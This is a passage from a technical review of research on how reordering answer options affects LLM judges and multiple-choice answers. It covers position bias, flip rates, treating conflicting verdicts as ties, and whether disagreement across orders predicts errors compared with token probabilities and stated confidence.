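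Qwen's results also suggest that flips can become more common on harder questions even when differences between repeats don't. JudgeBench asks judges to identify correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, and Qwen's agreement with the answer key there was low (0.289, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Qwen flipped almost twice as often there as on MT-Bench, but its repeats still differed only 2.1% of the time. This fits the combined reading, in which a steady position bias decides more cases when the judge can't tell the responses apart. However, the benchmarks also differ in other ways, including that MT-Bench allows ties.

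### Fifty trials per question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same task. Yagubyan calls this percentage the flip rate. It was above 20% for more than a quarter of the tasks, while for many others the verdict never changed.

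At temperature 0, the average fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of GPT-4o-mini's variation therefore came from sampling. Yagubyan attributes the rest to small differences in how the service runs the model.

That explanation is uncertain because the study isn't a clean test of repeating the same order. The paper describes the trials as identical evaluations but also reports randomizing the order of the responses across trials. If each verdict records the chosen response rather than its position, a judge that always chose the first position would appear to choose at random, even at temperature 0.

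As the judge, GPT-4o-mini preferred "Response A" on 72% of the tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a position bias toward the first slot. But Response A always came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the judge may have preferred its own output, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

In the study, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% agreement took 11 trials. The study deliberately compared two responses of similar quality, so clearer comparisons would probably need fewer trials. Repeating one fixed order also makes a biased verdict more stable. With Qwen 3 8B, more repeats would mostly confirm whichever response the order favored.

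### Variation within and between orders

When a model is given the same order repeatedly, the variation in its answers shows how evenly its choices are spread. Any variation between orders beyond what those repeats produce shows how much the order changes its choices. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested include an example of each combination of the two.

| Repeats of one order | Extra change between orders | What the combination suggests | Example |
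|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely differ | Little | A preference that outweighs both noise and order, or a weak one that the decoder makes look firm | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Rarely differ | Much | A choice that depends on position, with a gap smaller than the order effect | Qwen 3 8B |
| Often differ | Little | A nearly even choice with little position bias, or a high temperature | GPT-5.4-mini on MT-Bench |
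| Often differ | Much | Both noise and position affecting the choice, often because the options are close | GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench |

Models can also give the same answer to most questions when sampled repeatedly. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the answer was the same in all 33 draws for 82.7% of question-model pairs. The draws covered two option orders, and the first-listed option gained only 2.1 percentage points on average.

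A model can often change its answers when the options are reordered without consistently favoring one position. In the two studies in *JEV versus LLMs*, Jev's flip rates were almost identical, but it leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no overall lean in the other.

The combination can also change with the temperature. Suppose a model's log-odds for hafnium are +0.4 when hafnium comes first and −0.4 when zirconium does. At temperature 0, its answer always changes when the order changes and never when the same order is repeated. At temperature 1, two answers differ 52% of the time if they come from different orders and 48% of the time if they come from the same order. Raising the temperature therefore moves the question from the second row of the table to the third, even though the model and its order effect are the same.

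Facet-Probe found a similar change. When the answer options were reordered, Gemini-Pro 3.1's excess flip rate fell from 5.2 points at temperature 0 to 1.7 points at higher temperatures. The variation in accuracy between orders, after removing decoder noise, fell much less, from 13.4 to 10.2 points. The order still mattered at higher temperatures, but sampling noise hid most of its effect on the flip rate.

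Paruchuri and colleagues also compared voting over repeated samples with voting over different orders. Repeated samples did 5–11 points better when the items being reordered were answer options. When the items were passages of evidence, different orders did as well or better, by up to 9 points with six calls. The pattern of disagreements suggested that the two methods capture different sources of uncertainty, so neither can replace the other.

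## Judges' flips on pairs whose quality gap is known

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Many evaluations repeat the comparison with the answers swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed a conservative rule under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Their alternative was to assign the order at random and let the bias balance out over many comparisons. They presented the tie as a scoring method and did not claim that the judge finds the two answers equally good. A later survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, does interpret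 it that way, describing a judge with conflicting verdicts as "unable to confidently distinguish the quality of the candidates".

The rule changes scores whether or not that interpretation is right. Suppose one model beats another in both orders on 60 questions, loses in both on 10, and the judge flips on the other 30. Its win rate is 75% if each flip counts as half a win, but 86% if flips are left out. *The Format is the Filter* counts each flip as half a win and warns that many unresolved comparisons pull all of a judge's win rates towards 50%, much as averaging over orders shrinks estimated preferences. Win rates from different judges are therefore not comparable.

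The two-order rule can also leave few comparisons with a winner. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested judges of edited images. One of them, qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images were swapped, but only 10.5% when the same order was repeated. The paper concludes that the rule "filters rather than resolves" the problem.

If a flip means that two answers are too close to call, flips should be common when the answers are similar in quality and become rare as the gap widens. Checking this requires a measure of the quality gap that does not depend on the judge's flips.

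### Flips become rarer as the gap widens

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5% of the time when the opponent was Claude-v1, whose performance was close to GPT-3.5's. The figure was 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The judges compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, which was Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. Every judge tended to be more consistent when the quality gap was larger, although there were many exceptions.

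However, Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, with flips counted as ties. If *W* is the share of questions a model wins in both orders and *L* is the share it loses in both, their gap is

|*W* − *L*| / 2

The gap cannot exceed half the share of consistent verdicts. A judge that flips on 60% of questions can show a gap of at most 0.2, and a gap of 0.4 requires at least 80% consistency. Some of the relationship between the gap and consistency therefore comes from the formula itself. The gap also compares two models over a set of questions, so it doesn't show how close any particular pair of answers was.

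Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided this circularity by choosing where the answers came from. For each of 650 questions, the easy set had answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard set had six answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash. A separate scoring model gave more similar scores to the answers in the hard set, and people took 10.4 minutes per comparison on the hard set and 7.3 minutes on the easy set.

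All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard set. Gemini-2.5-Pro's inconsistency rose from 7.2% to 25.0%, and GPT-5-Chat's rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. These rates include chance variation and cases where the judge declared a tie in only one order. Human inconsistency rose from 14.5% to 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders, so those rates also include disagreement between people.

### Consistency and rankings from human ratings

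Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured the quality gap with human ratings of individual texts. They took 200 texts each from CLEAR, a collection of school reading passages that teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0, a collection of student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6.

Six language models judged each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker compared consistency on close pairs (the quarter with the smallest gaps in human ratings) and far pairs (the quarter with the largest). They also used each judge's verdicts to rank the texts and correlated that ranking with the human one.

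| Judge | CLEAR: consistency, close / far | CLEAR: flips favoring first slot | CLEAR: correlation with human ranking | ASAP: consistency, close / far | ASAP: flips favoring first slot | ASAP: correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 / 0.90 | 61% | 0.691 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 21% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 / 0.96 | 97% | 0.825 | 0.62 / 0.84 | 3% | 0.674 |
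| Ministral-3-3B | 0.70 / 0.92 | 89% | 0.755 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 2% | 0.726 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 / 0.97 | 89% | 0.788 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 2% | 0.690 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.09 / 0.46 | 100% | 0.676 | 0.19 / 0.53 | 100% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.57 / 0.96 | 99% | 0.830 | 0.78 / 0.95 | 86% | 0.735 |

Every judge was more consistent on far pairs than on close ones. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept its choice on 66% of close pairs and 96% of far pairs in CLEAR. But closeness doesn't explain the direction of the flips. GPT-5.4-mini's flips almost all favored the first slot on CLEAR and the second on ASAP, whereas random variation between evenly matched texts would favor each slot about half the time. This fits the combined reading, in which a small gap lets a position bias determine the answer. Some of the GPT models' flips may still be due to chance, because their outputs were not fully deterministic.

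Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, if two texts differ in quality by Δ, the stronger one is e^Δ times as likely to win as the weaker one. A verdict's log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the model, is the logarithm of its probability, so reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by Δ.

If the quality gap between two texts is 0.1, the better text has a 52.5% chance of winning, and reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by only 0.1. If the gap is 3, the better text has a 95.3% chance of winning, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by 3. The second reversal counts 30 times as much in the log-likelihood, but an ordinary flip rate weights both equally.

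Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The resulting rankings were worse when more of the errors fell on pairs far apart in quality.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on far pairs (p = 0.001 after correcting for five tests) and 0.245 with consistency on close pairs. Its correlation with overall consistency was 0.559, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.198).

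Twelve results from six judges are too few to rule out a real link between overall consistency and ranking accuracy. Before the correction, the p-value for the overall correlation of 0.559 would have been about 0.07. The far-pair correlation depends less on a single judge. Recalculating from the published figures without Gemma-3-4B, which is unusually inconsistent, lowers the far-pair correlation only to about 0.85, but lowers the overall correlation to about 0.24.

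Feng and colleagues found a stronger link between overall inconsistency and errors. Across their 13 judges, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar, a benchmark where one response is correct and the other is superficially appealing. They measured this inconsistency on their easy set, where the quality gaps were mostly wide, so the result is compatible with Brocai and Becker's finding about far pairs. The judges also varied widely in general ability, which could affect both consistency and accuracy.

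Flips on close pairs are harmless to a ranking only if both orders are used equally. In one experiment in *The Format is the Filter*, each pair appeared once, always in the order the responses were listed. With four responses, the judge Nemotron ranked the first-listed one highest in 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected without a position effect.

### Gemma-3-4B's flips on far pairs

Gemma-3-4B kept its choice when the order was reversed on only 46% of CLEAR's far pairs, the ones teachers had rated furthest apart. If each flip meant that the model detected no difference, it would have missed the difference in more than half of these pairs. Yet the ranking derived from its choices had a correlation of 0.676 with the human ranking, close to the 0.691 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its choice on 90% of far pairs.

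A judge can flip on most pairs and still rank texts well. Suppose five texts have strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge measures these strengths perfectly but adds 2.5 points to whichever text comes first. It chooses the same text in both orders only when the gap is greater than 2.5, which is true of three of the ten pairs: 4 against 0, 4 against 1, and 3 against 0. On the other seven, it picks whichever text comes first.

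Now score each flip as a tie, worth half a point to each text.

| Strength of text | Wins in both orders | Flips scored as ties | Losses in both orders | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The ranking is perfect even though the judge flipped on 70% of the pairs. The seven pairs scored as ties all contain texts of unequal strength, and the judge detected a difference in each. Scoring flips as ties can therefore produce a good ranking even when "too close to call" describes the individual pairs poorly.

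In the same example, text 4 ties with text 2, and text 2 ties with text 0, but text 4 beats text 0. This would be a contradiction if a tie meant equal quality. Brocai and Becker found this pattern in 27.2% of the sets of three texts that Gemma-3-4B judged on CLEAR and 29.3% on ASAP. They point out that it can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to settle a verdict can add up to one that is large enough.

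Gemma-3-4B's flips all favored the first slot, as in the example. Brocai and Becker describe the model as indecisive, but it may have had a constant bias towards the first slot instead of choosing that slot only when undecided. In either case, it flipped on many pairs that people considered far apart in quality.

This doesn't prove that Gemma-3-4B detected a difference in every pair it flipped on. Its ranking was far from perfect, and Brocai and Becker note that it could not sort texts in the middle of the range.

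### Near-identical and identical pairs

Some tests use answers that are as similar as possible. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2%, and Claude-v1 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75.0% of cases.

These judges were allowed to declare a tie, and they always did when the two answers were identical. A flip between two merely similar answers is therefore weak evidence that the judge found them equal.

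In a recent benchmark, models compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story. Lech Mazur (2026) announced it in April in a thread that links to its GitHub repository, "position_bias". According to *Ingest*, the repository held 193 pairs of stories and 10,422 model answers on the day of the announcement. That is exactly enough for 27 models to judge every pair in both orders.

The median model flipped in 45% of decisive pairs, those for which it chose a winner. GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate, at 66%. On average, models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7.

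Near-identical pairs help expose position bias because there is little difference in quality to outweigh it. A judge making independent random choices, with no order effect, would be expected to flip on at most half the pairs. GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The median flip rate of 45% is below that limit, but the average lean towards the first story still points to a position effect.

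None of these pairs has a large quality gap, so they can't show how often a judge would flip when one story is clearly better, or whether flips identify close pairs. The flip rate also depends on how often a model doesn't pick a winner. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but gave decisive results for only 55% of pairs.

When a judge compares two identical responses, any verdict other than a tie must reflect position or chance. *The Format is the Filter* ran 4,000 such comparisons with each of three judges. DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a tie in 95.8% of them and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6%. Nemotron returned a tie in only 42.3% and usually picked the response shown first in the rest.

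DeepSeek and Qwen recognized identical responses as equal, but still leaned towards the second slot when the responses differed. Exact copies are easy to recognize, so the judgments on identical pairs don't show how these models would treat two different responses of equal quality.

### Human ratings are not the judge's own gap

The main limit of all these comparisons is that a quality gap measured from outside the model may differ from the gap the judge responds to. People might consider one essay much better because of its argument, while a model that gives more weight to vocabulary rates the two nearly equal. A flip on that pair could correctly indicate that the choice was close for the model. Brocai and Becker suggest that this kind of mismatch explains the remaining flips on far pairs.

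Judges can also be consistent when human scores show no quality gap. In ASAP, people gave equal scores to the two essays in 28.2% of pairs, but five of the six judges still chose the same essay in both orders on 62–78% of those pairs. Six score levels are too few to show small differences in quality, so the judges might have detected differences that the scores missed. They might also have preferred a feature that people didn't reward.

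A judge's preference between two responses can be only loosely related to the gap in their quality. *The Format is the Filter* estimated each judge's preference from its verdicts in both orders, then compared it with the difference between GPT-4's quality scores for the two responses. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.10 for Nemotron. These are correlations with another model's ratings, and the coarse verdict scale may have weakened them.

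Researchers can instead look in the judge's own output for signs that a decision was close. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) did this with four small open models on JudgeBench. On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge.

Shaik and colleagues then tried to predict flips from the difference between the judge's scores for the two possible verdict tokens. If flips were close calls, a small difference should predict them well. The AUROC ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance, to 0.74. But the judges wrote brief reasoning before their verdict, so the scores may have reflected a decision already made in that reasoning.

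A classifier trained on the models' internal activations just before the verdict did better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. The activations therefore contained information about sensitivity to order that the verdict scores did not capture. The result doesn't show whether that information was about the answers' closeness in quality, position bias or both.

Some judges also flip after giving one answer a high probability. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted flips where the judge's confidence in its original verdict was at least 90%, and found that Gemini 3 Flash often made such flips on JudgeBench. Scoring such a flip as a tie treats the judge as undecided, even though its probability strongly favored one answer in the original order.

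## Tests of whether disagreement across orders predicts wrong answers

When questions have known right answers, researchers can test whether a model is wrong more often when its answer changes with the order of the options. They ask each question with the options in several orders, take the model's most frequent answer, and use the share of orders that produced it as a confidence score. They then check whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and whether answers that score 75% are right about 75% of the time.

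Agreement tends to overstate confidence when a researcher tries only a few orders. A model that guesses at random between two options gives the same answer in both orders half the time. Those answers have 100% agreement, but only half of them are right.

### A worked example with 24 orders

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each with the options in all 24 orders. A researcher grades the model's most frequent answer to each question, as Zheng and colleagues do, and gets these hypothetical results.

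| Agreement share | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 24 orders (100%) | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| 18 of 24 orders (75%) | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 12 of 24 orders (50%) | 20 | 3 | 15% |

Agreement across orders separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one has higher agreement 67% of the time and the two tie 25% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. A user who accepted only unanimous answers would keep half of all answers and raise accuracy from 60% to 84%.

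But the agreement score greatly overstates accuracy. Answers with 75% agreement are right only half the time, and agreement averages 82.5% while the model's accuracy is 60%.

The researcher could use graded questions of the same kind to correct the confidence levels, for example by relabeling 75% agreement as 50% confidence. This would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. It also wouldn't separate the eight wrong answers with perfect agreement from the 42 right ones, because all 50 have the same score.

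### Six orders of a psychology exam

In *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, Leonidas Zotos, Hedderik van Rijn and Malvina Nissim gave four open models 451 unpublished questions from a biopsychology course. Each question had three options, which can be arranged in six orders. They report how often each model chose the same option in all six orders, separately for questions it got right and wrong. The last two columns below follow from those figures.

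| Model | Accuracy | Right answers unchanged | Wrong answers unchanged | Accuracy when unchanged | Accuracy when changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 75% | 32% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 94% | 57% | 94% | 56% |
| Yi 34B | 84% | 57% | 10% | 97% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 63% | 22% | 89% | 57% |

Changes in the answer across orders helped predict errors for all four models. Scoring an unchanged answer 1 and a changed answer 0 gives an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.73. Using the share of orders that agree as the score might raise the AUROC, because an answer that changes in one order would then score higher than one that changes in three.

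When reordering the answers changed Yi's choice, its overall answer was still right 72% of the time, compared with 53% for Llama 3 8B. A user would therefore need to test each model on questions with known answers before using changed choices to estimate its probability of error.

Zotos and colleagues did not repeat the questions in a fixed order, so their results don't show whether reordering predicts wrong answers better than plain repetition does. They did compare reordering with token probabilities. For three of the models, the share of orders in which the model chose the right option had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.98, across questions, with that option's average probability. For Llama 3 70B, which rarely changed its answer, the correlation was 0.63.

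### Predicting which questions students find hard

Zotos and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's uncertainty could predict how well students would do. For each option, they compared the share of orders in which a model chose it with the share of students who chose it. The correlations were weak, below 0.5 over the full set of questions. For the correct option, Mistral's correlation with the students was 0.25 using its choices across orders and 0.23 using its token probabilities.

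*Are You Doubtful?* extended this work to nine open models and three exams: 819 biopsychology questions, 667 from the United States medical licensing exam, and 793 from Cambridge reading tests. Each model answered each question with the choices in up to ten orders. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted from the results what share of students would answer each question correctly.

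The table gives the root mean squared error on questions held back for testing, so lower is better. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the medical exam uses a different difficulty scale.

| Information about the models | Biopsychology | Medical licensing | Cambridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same prediction every time) | 0.1667 | 0.3110 | 0.1833 |
| Choices across orders | 0.1543 | 0.3155 | 0.1788 |
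| Token probabilities averaged over orders | 0.1473 | 0.3041 | 0.1770 |
| Both | 0.1460 | 0.3034 | 0.1754 |

Both measures came from the same set of orders, so the comparison is fair in terms of compute. Token probabilities gave better predictions on all three exams. Adding the choices across orders to the token probabilities reduced the error by less than 0.002 on each exam. On the medical exam, predictions from the choices alone were slightly worse than predicting the same difficulty for every question.

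Both measures also require the answer key, because they record how often, or with what probability, a model chose the correct option. A model that gave the same wrong answer in all ten orders would score zero, and so would one that switched among several wrong answers. The measures therefore mix accuracy with stability, and a user who doesn't already know the answer can't use them to tell when a model is likely to be wrong.

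An appendix reports each model's average agreement for whichever option it chose, a measure that needs no answer key. On all three exams, every model had higher agreement when it was right than when it was wrong. On the medical exam, Qwen2.5-3B's agreement averaged 74% for right answers and 65% for wrong ones. Its overall average was 69%, about 21 points above its accuracy of 48%. Average agreement exceeded accuracy for eight of the nine models on that exam.

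Agreement across orders was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B answered 63% of the medical questions correctly. Its agreement averaged 59%, while the probability it assigned to its chosen option averaged only 34%.

### Flip rates of whole tests

A flip rate can also describe a model's performance on a whole test. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks, using every possible order of the answer options (120 orders for questions with five options). They then used R², the share of the variation between results that a measure accounts for, to assess which measures requiring less computation could replace the full flip rate.

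The average probability of the correct answer had an R² of about 0.89, even with only the original order. A flip rate based on rotating each option through every position did better, at 0.95. With only two orders, the R² depended heavily on which two were used. The original order and its reverse gave 0.83, but a randomly chosen pair gave 0.48.

The flip rate from the rotations also correlated strongly with accuracy in the original order (R² = 0.90), but each data point is one model's result on one task. Models flipped more on tests where they did badly, partly because a model that changes its answer to a question must be wrong in at least one order. The correlation doesn't show which answers on a given test are wrong.

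Flip rates are also unreliable for comparing uncertainty between models. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang and colleagues added answer options and found that Gemma 4 12B became uncertain on as many questions as Qwen3-8B. Gemma's predictions were no more certain than Qwen's, but shuffling changed fewer of its answers because it was less sensitive to order.

### Comparison with other confidence scores

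Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, compared eight uncertainty scores on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They tested 12 models, shuffled each question's options into up to four orders, and drew ten responses per order at a temperature of 0.6. All the scores used this procedure, so none had the advantage of extra model calls.

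Two especially relevant scores are sample consistency, which is the share of responses that match the majority answer, and label probability, which is based on the probability of the token for the chosen option, such as "A".

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: consistency / label probability | Calibration error: consistency / label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.657 / 0.720 | 0.281 / 0.205 |
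| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.571 / 0.642 | 0.426 / 0.398 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.561 / 0.551 | 0.390 / 0.531 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.549 / 0.491 | 0.451 / 0.333 |

Label probability had the higher AUROC for 10 of the 12 models and the lower calibration error for 11. The calibration figures, unlike the AUROCs, depend partly on how Fazla and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Sample consistency depends both on whether responses agree across orders and on how much they vary by chance within an order. Fazla and colleagues do not report the two separately, so their results are evidence about uncertainty scores in a test with shuffled options, but don't show what the shuffling contributed.

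Other studies have kept the prompt the same and compared stated confidence with agreement across repeated samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models that reason at length before answering. On 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice, they asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. They compared three scores: the average stated confidence in the majority answer, the share of samples that gave that answer, and the mean of the two.

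| Score and number of calls | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other sciences | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 2 calls | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement, 2 calls | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Both, 2 calls | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, 8 calls | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 calls | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, 8 calls | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

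With two calls, the combined score ranked answers better than either stated confidence or agreement did with eight. A user could use two calls to ask the same question twice and request a confidence each time, so changing the answer order for the second call is only worthwhile if it works better than repeating the question unchanged.

Stated confidence can be of little use in some models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) asked ten-option questions with the options in two different orders. The original model's stated confidence barely changed between orders, but it was near 0.9 for almost every answer, so this stability didn't show that the model could recognize its own errors.

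Comparisons like these are safest when the model and the questions stay the same. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that AUROC and similar measures can depend heavily on how well the model performs, which makes it hard to judge an uncertainty score by itself. In a related result from Fazla and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's uncertainty scores worked best on MRI scans, where the model's accuracy was 69%. No score had an AUROC much above 0.6 on tissue slides, where accuracy was 32%.

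Huang, Li and colleagues propose rank-calibration, which checks only whether average correctness falls as uncertainty rises. The invented score with 24 orders would pass this check even though its percentages are far too high, because accuracy falls from 84% to 50% to 15% as agreement drops.

### Rewording is a different test

Researchers have also measured inconsistency by rewording questions. Rewording can change how a model interprets the problem, whereas reordering leaves the text of the question and each option unchanged. A model could be sensitive to one but not the other.

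Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, used two sets of 500 mathematics problems. For HARP, the multiple-choice set, they made seven versions of each problem, including a dialogue, an outline and a Chinese translation. They did not change the order or labels of the options. They measured inconsistency as the share of pairs among the seven answers that did not match, and difficulty as the share of other models that got the problem wrong.

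The rank correlation between inconsistency and difficulty was 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on the other set, from the American Mathematics Competitions. Bao and colleagues also drew seven answers to the original wording and calculated their entropy. This entropy had a correlation of 0.51 with difficulty on both sets, so rewording the question was only slightly better than repeating it for the same number of answers.

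Part of that advantage could come from the scoring. When a program could not extract an answer from a response, Bao and colleagues counted the response as a mismatch in the rewording test but dropped it from the entropy calculation. For one HARP problem, the seven versions produced two answers of E, three of A and two that the program could not read. The inconsistency score was 0.81, but dropping the two unreadable answers would have made it 0.60.

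In another of their examples, Qwen3-8B got an easy problem wrong in its original wording but answered all seven rewordings correctly. Its inconsistency score was zero because the score left out the original answer. An agreement score for reordered options would have the same flaw if it left out the model's answer for the order that the user sees.

### Wrong answers that survive every order

Reordering cannot reveal an error when the model favors the wrong option strongly enough to choose it in any position. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that zirconium melts at a higher temperature than hafnium. Its log-odds of choosing zirconium are 3, plus 1 when zirconium is listed first and minus 1 when it is listed second. The model then chooses zirconium 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% of the time when it comes second. If a test samples one answer in each order, both answers will be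 zirconium 86% of the time, and the model will appear fully consistent despite being wrong.

Wrong answers that stayed the same across orders were common in the psychology exam. Llama 3 70B got about 46 of the 451 questions wrong and gave the same answer to roughly 26 of those in all six orders. Accepting only its unchanged answers would have raised its accuracy from 90% to 94%.

The problem may be worse in stronger models, because their remaining errors could be more consistent across orders. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers on the biopsychology questions averaged 64% agreement, compared with 88% for Qwen2.5-72B's. But the larger model made only about 48 errors, and some of those might be due to mistakes in the answer key.

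Voting across orders does little to correct such errors. In *Maya a1*, a confidence-weighted vote over about four orders raised the base model's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7%. Most of the model's errors were the same in every order. Paruchuri and colleagues also found a modest gain, of about two points, when they accepted only answers on which two calls agreed.

Other uncertainty scores can miss these errors too. Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a confidence score read from a model's internal activations averaged 0.71 on training questions that the model never answered correctly.

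### Right answers that flip

A strong slot preference causes the opposite failure, in which a model has good information about the answer but still changes its choice. Suppose the right option in a four-option question scores 2 points higher than each of the others, but being in slot A adds 3 points. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the option in slot A, so its agreement share is 25%, the same as for a model that has no information about the answer and always chooses "A".

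The model's probabilities still contain information that is missing from its choices. At a temperature of 1, it gives the right option a probability of 98% when it is in slot A and 25% when it is elsewhere. Averaged over all orders, the right option has a probability of 43% and each wrong option has 19%. This is one reason token probabilities can predict errors better than agreement does, even when both come from the same calls.

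Yi 34B's results look like a milder case. It answered 84% of the psychology questions correctly, more than Llama 3 8B, but kept the same choice in all six orders on only 49%, compared with 65% for Llama. Its choice changed on 43% of the questions it got right. Zotos and colleagues do not report which slots Yi favored, so a steady slot preference is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

A slot preference can also inflate agreement if the orders are unbalanced. If a researcher tries six random orders and the right option is in slot A in five of them, the model in the example will choose it five times out of six. Rotating the options so that each appears in every slot equally often prevents this.

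### Difficulty can cause both errors and flips

A score may predict errors well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. A question's difficulty could make both errors and flips more likely, without flips providing any further information about what the model knows.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and the rest are hard. The model gets 95% of the easy ones right and flips on 5% of them. On the hard ones, it gets 55% right and flips on 45%. Within each half, flips are unrelated to whether the answer is right. Over the whole test, 80% of answers without a flip are right, compared with 59% of answers with one. Flips appear to predict errors only because they are more common on hard questions, so a teacher's guess at which questions are hard would serve the same purpose.

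Difficulty and lack of knowledge overlap. A question about an obscure metal is hard because few people or models have learned the answer, so more knowledge would reduce both errors and flips on it. But questions can also be hard because they need a long calculation, have confusing wording, or allow more than one defensible answer, and more facts would not necessarily help with these.

Bao and colleagues' rewording tests suggest that a model's inconsistency reflects a problem's difficulty beyond whether that model gets it wrong. Among problems that a model had answered correctly, its inconsistency had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of other models that failed. Among those it had answered wrongly, the correlation was 0.18. A model's unstable right answers therefore tended to be on problems that other models often got wrong. This could mean that the models lacked the same knowledge, or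 that something about the problems made any solver less reliable.

Researchers could reduce the influence of difficulty by comparing flips and errors among questions that other models or students find equally hard. This would show whether flips provide information about this model in particular. To show that missing knowledge causes the flips, they would also need to change what the model knows while keeping the question the same. Labruna and colleagues came close to this when they removed the passage that contained the answer.

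### What reordering has to add

Repeated sampling in one order already gives an agreement score, and a single call can give token probabilities. These methods are simpler or use less compute than reordering. Reordering counts as a distinct measure of uncertainty only if it helps predict errors in a way that they do not.

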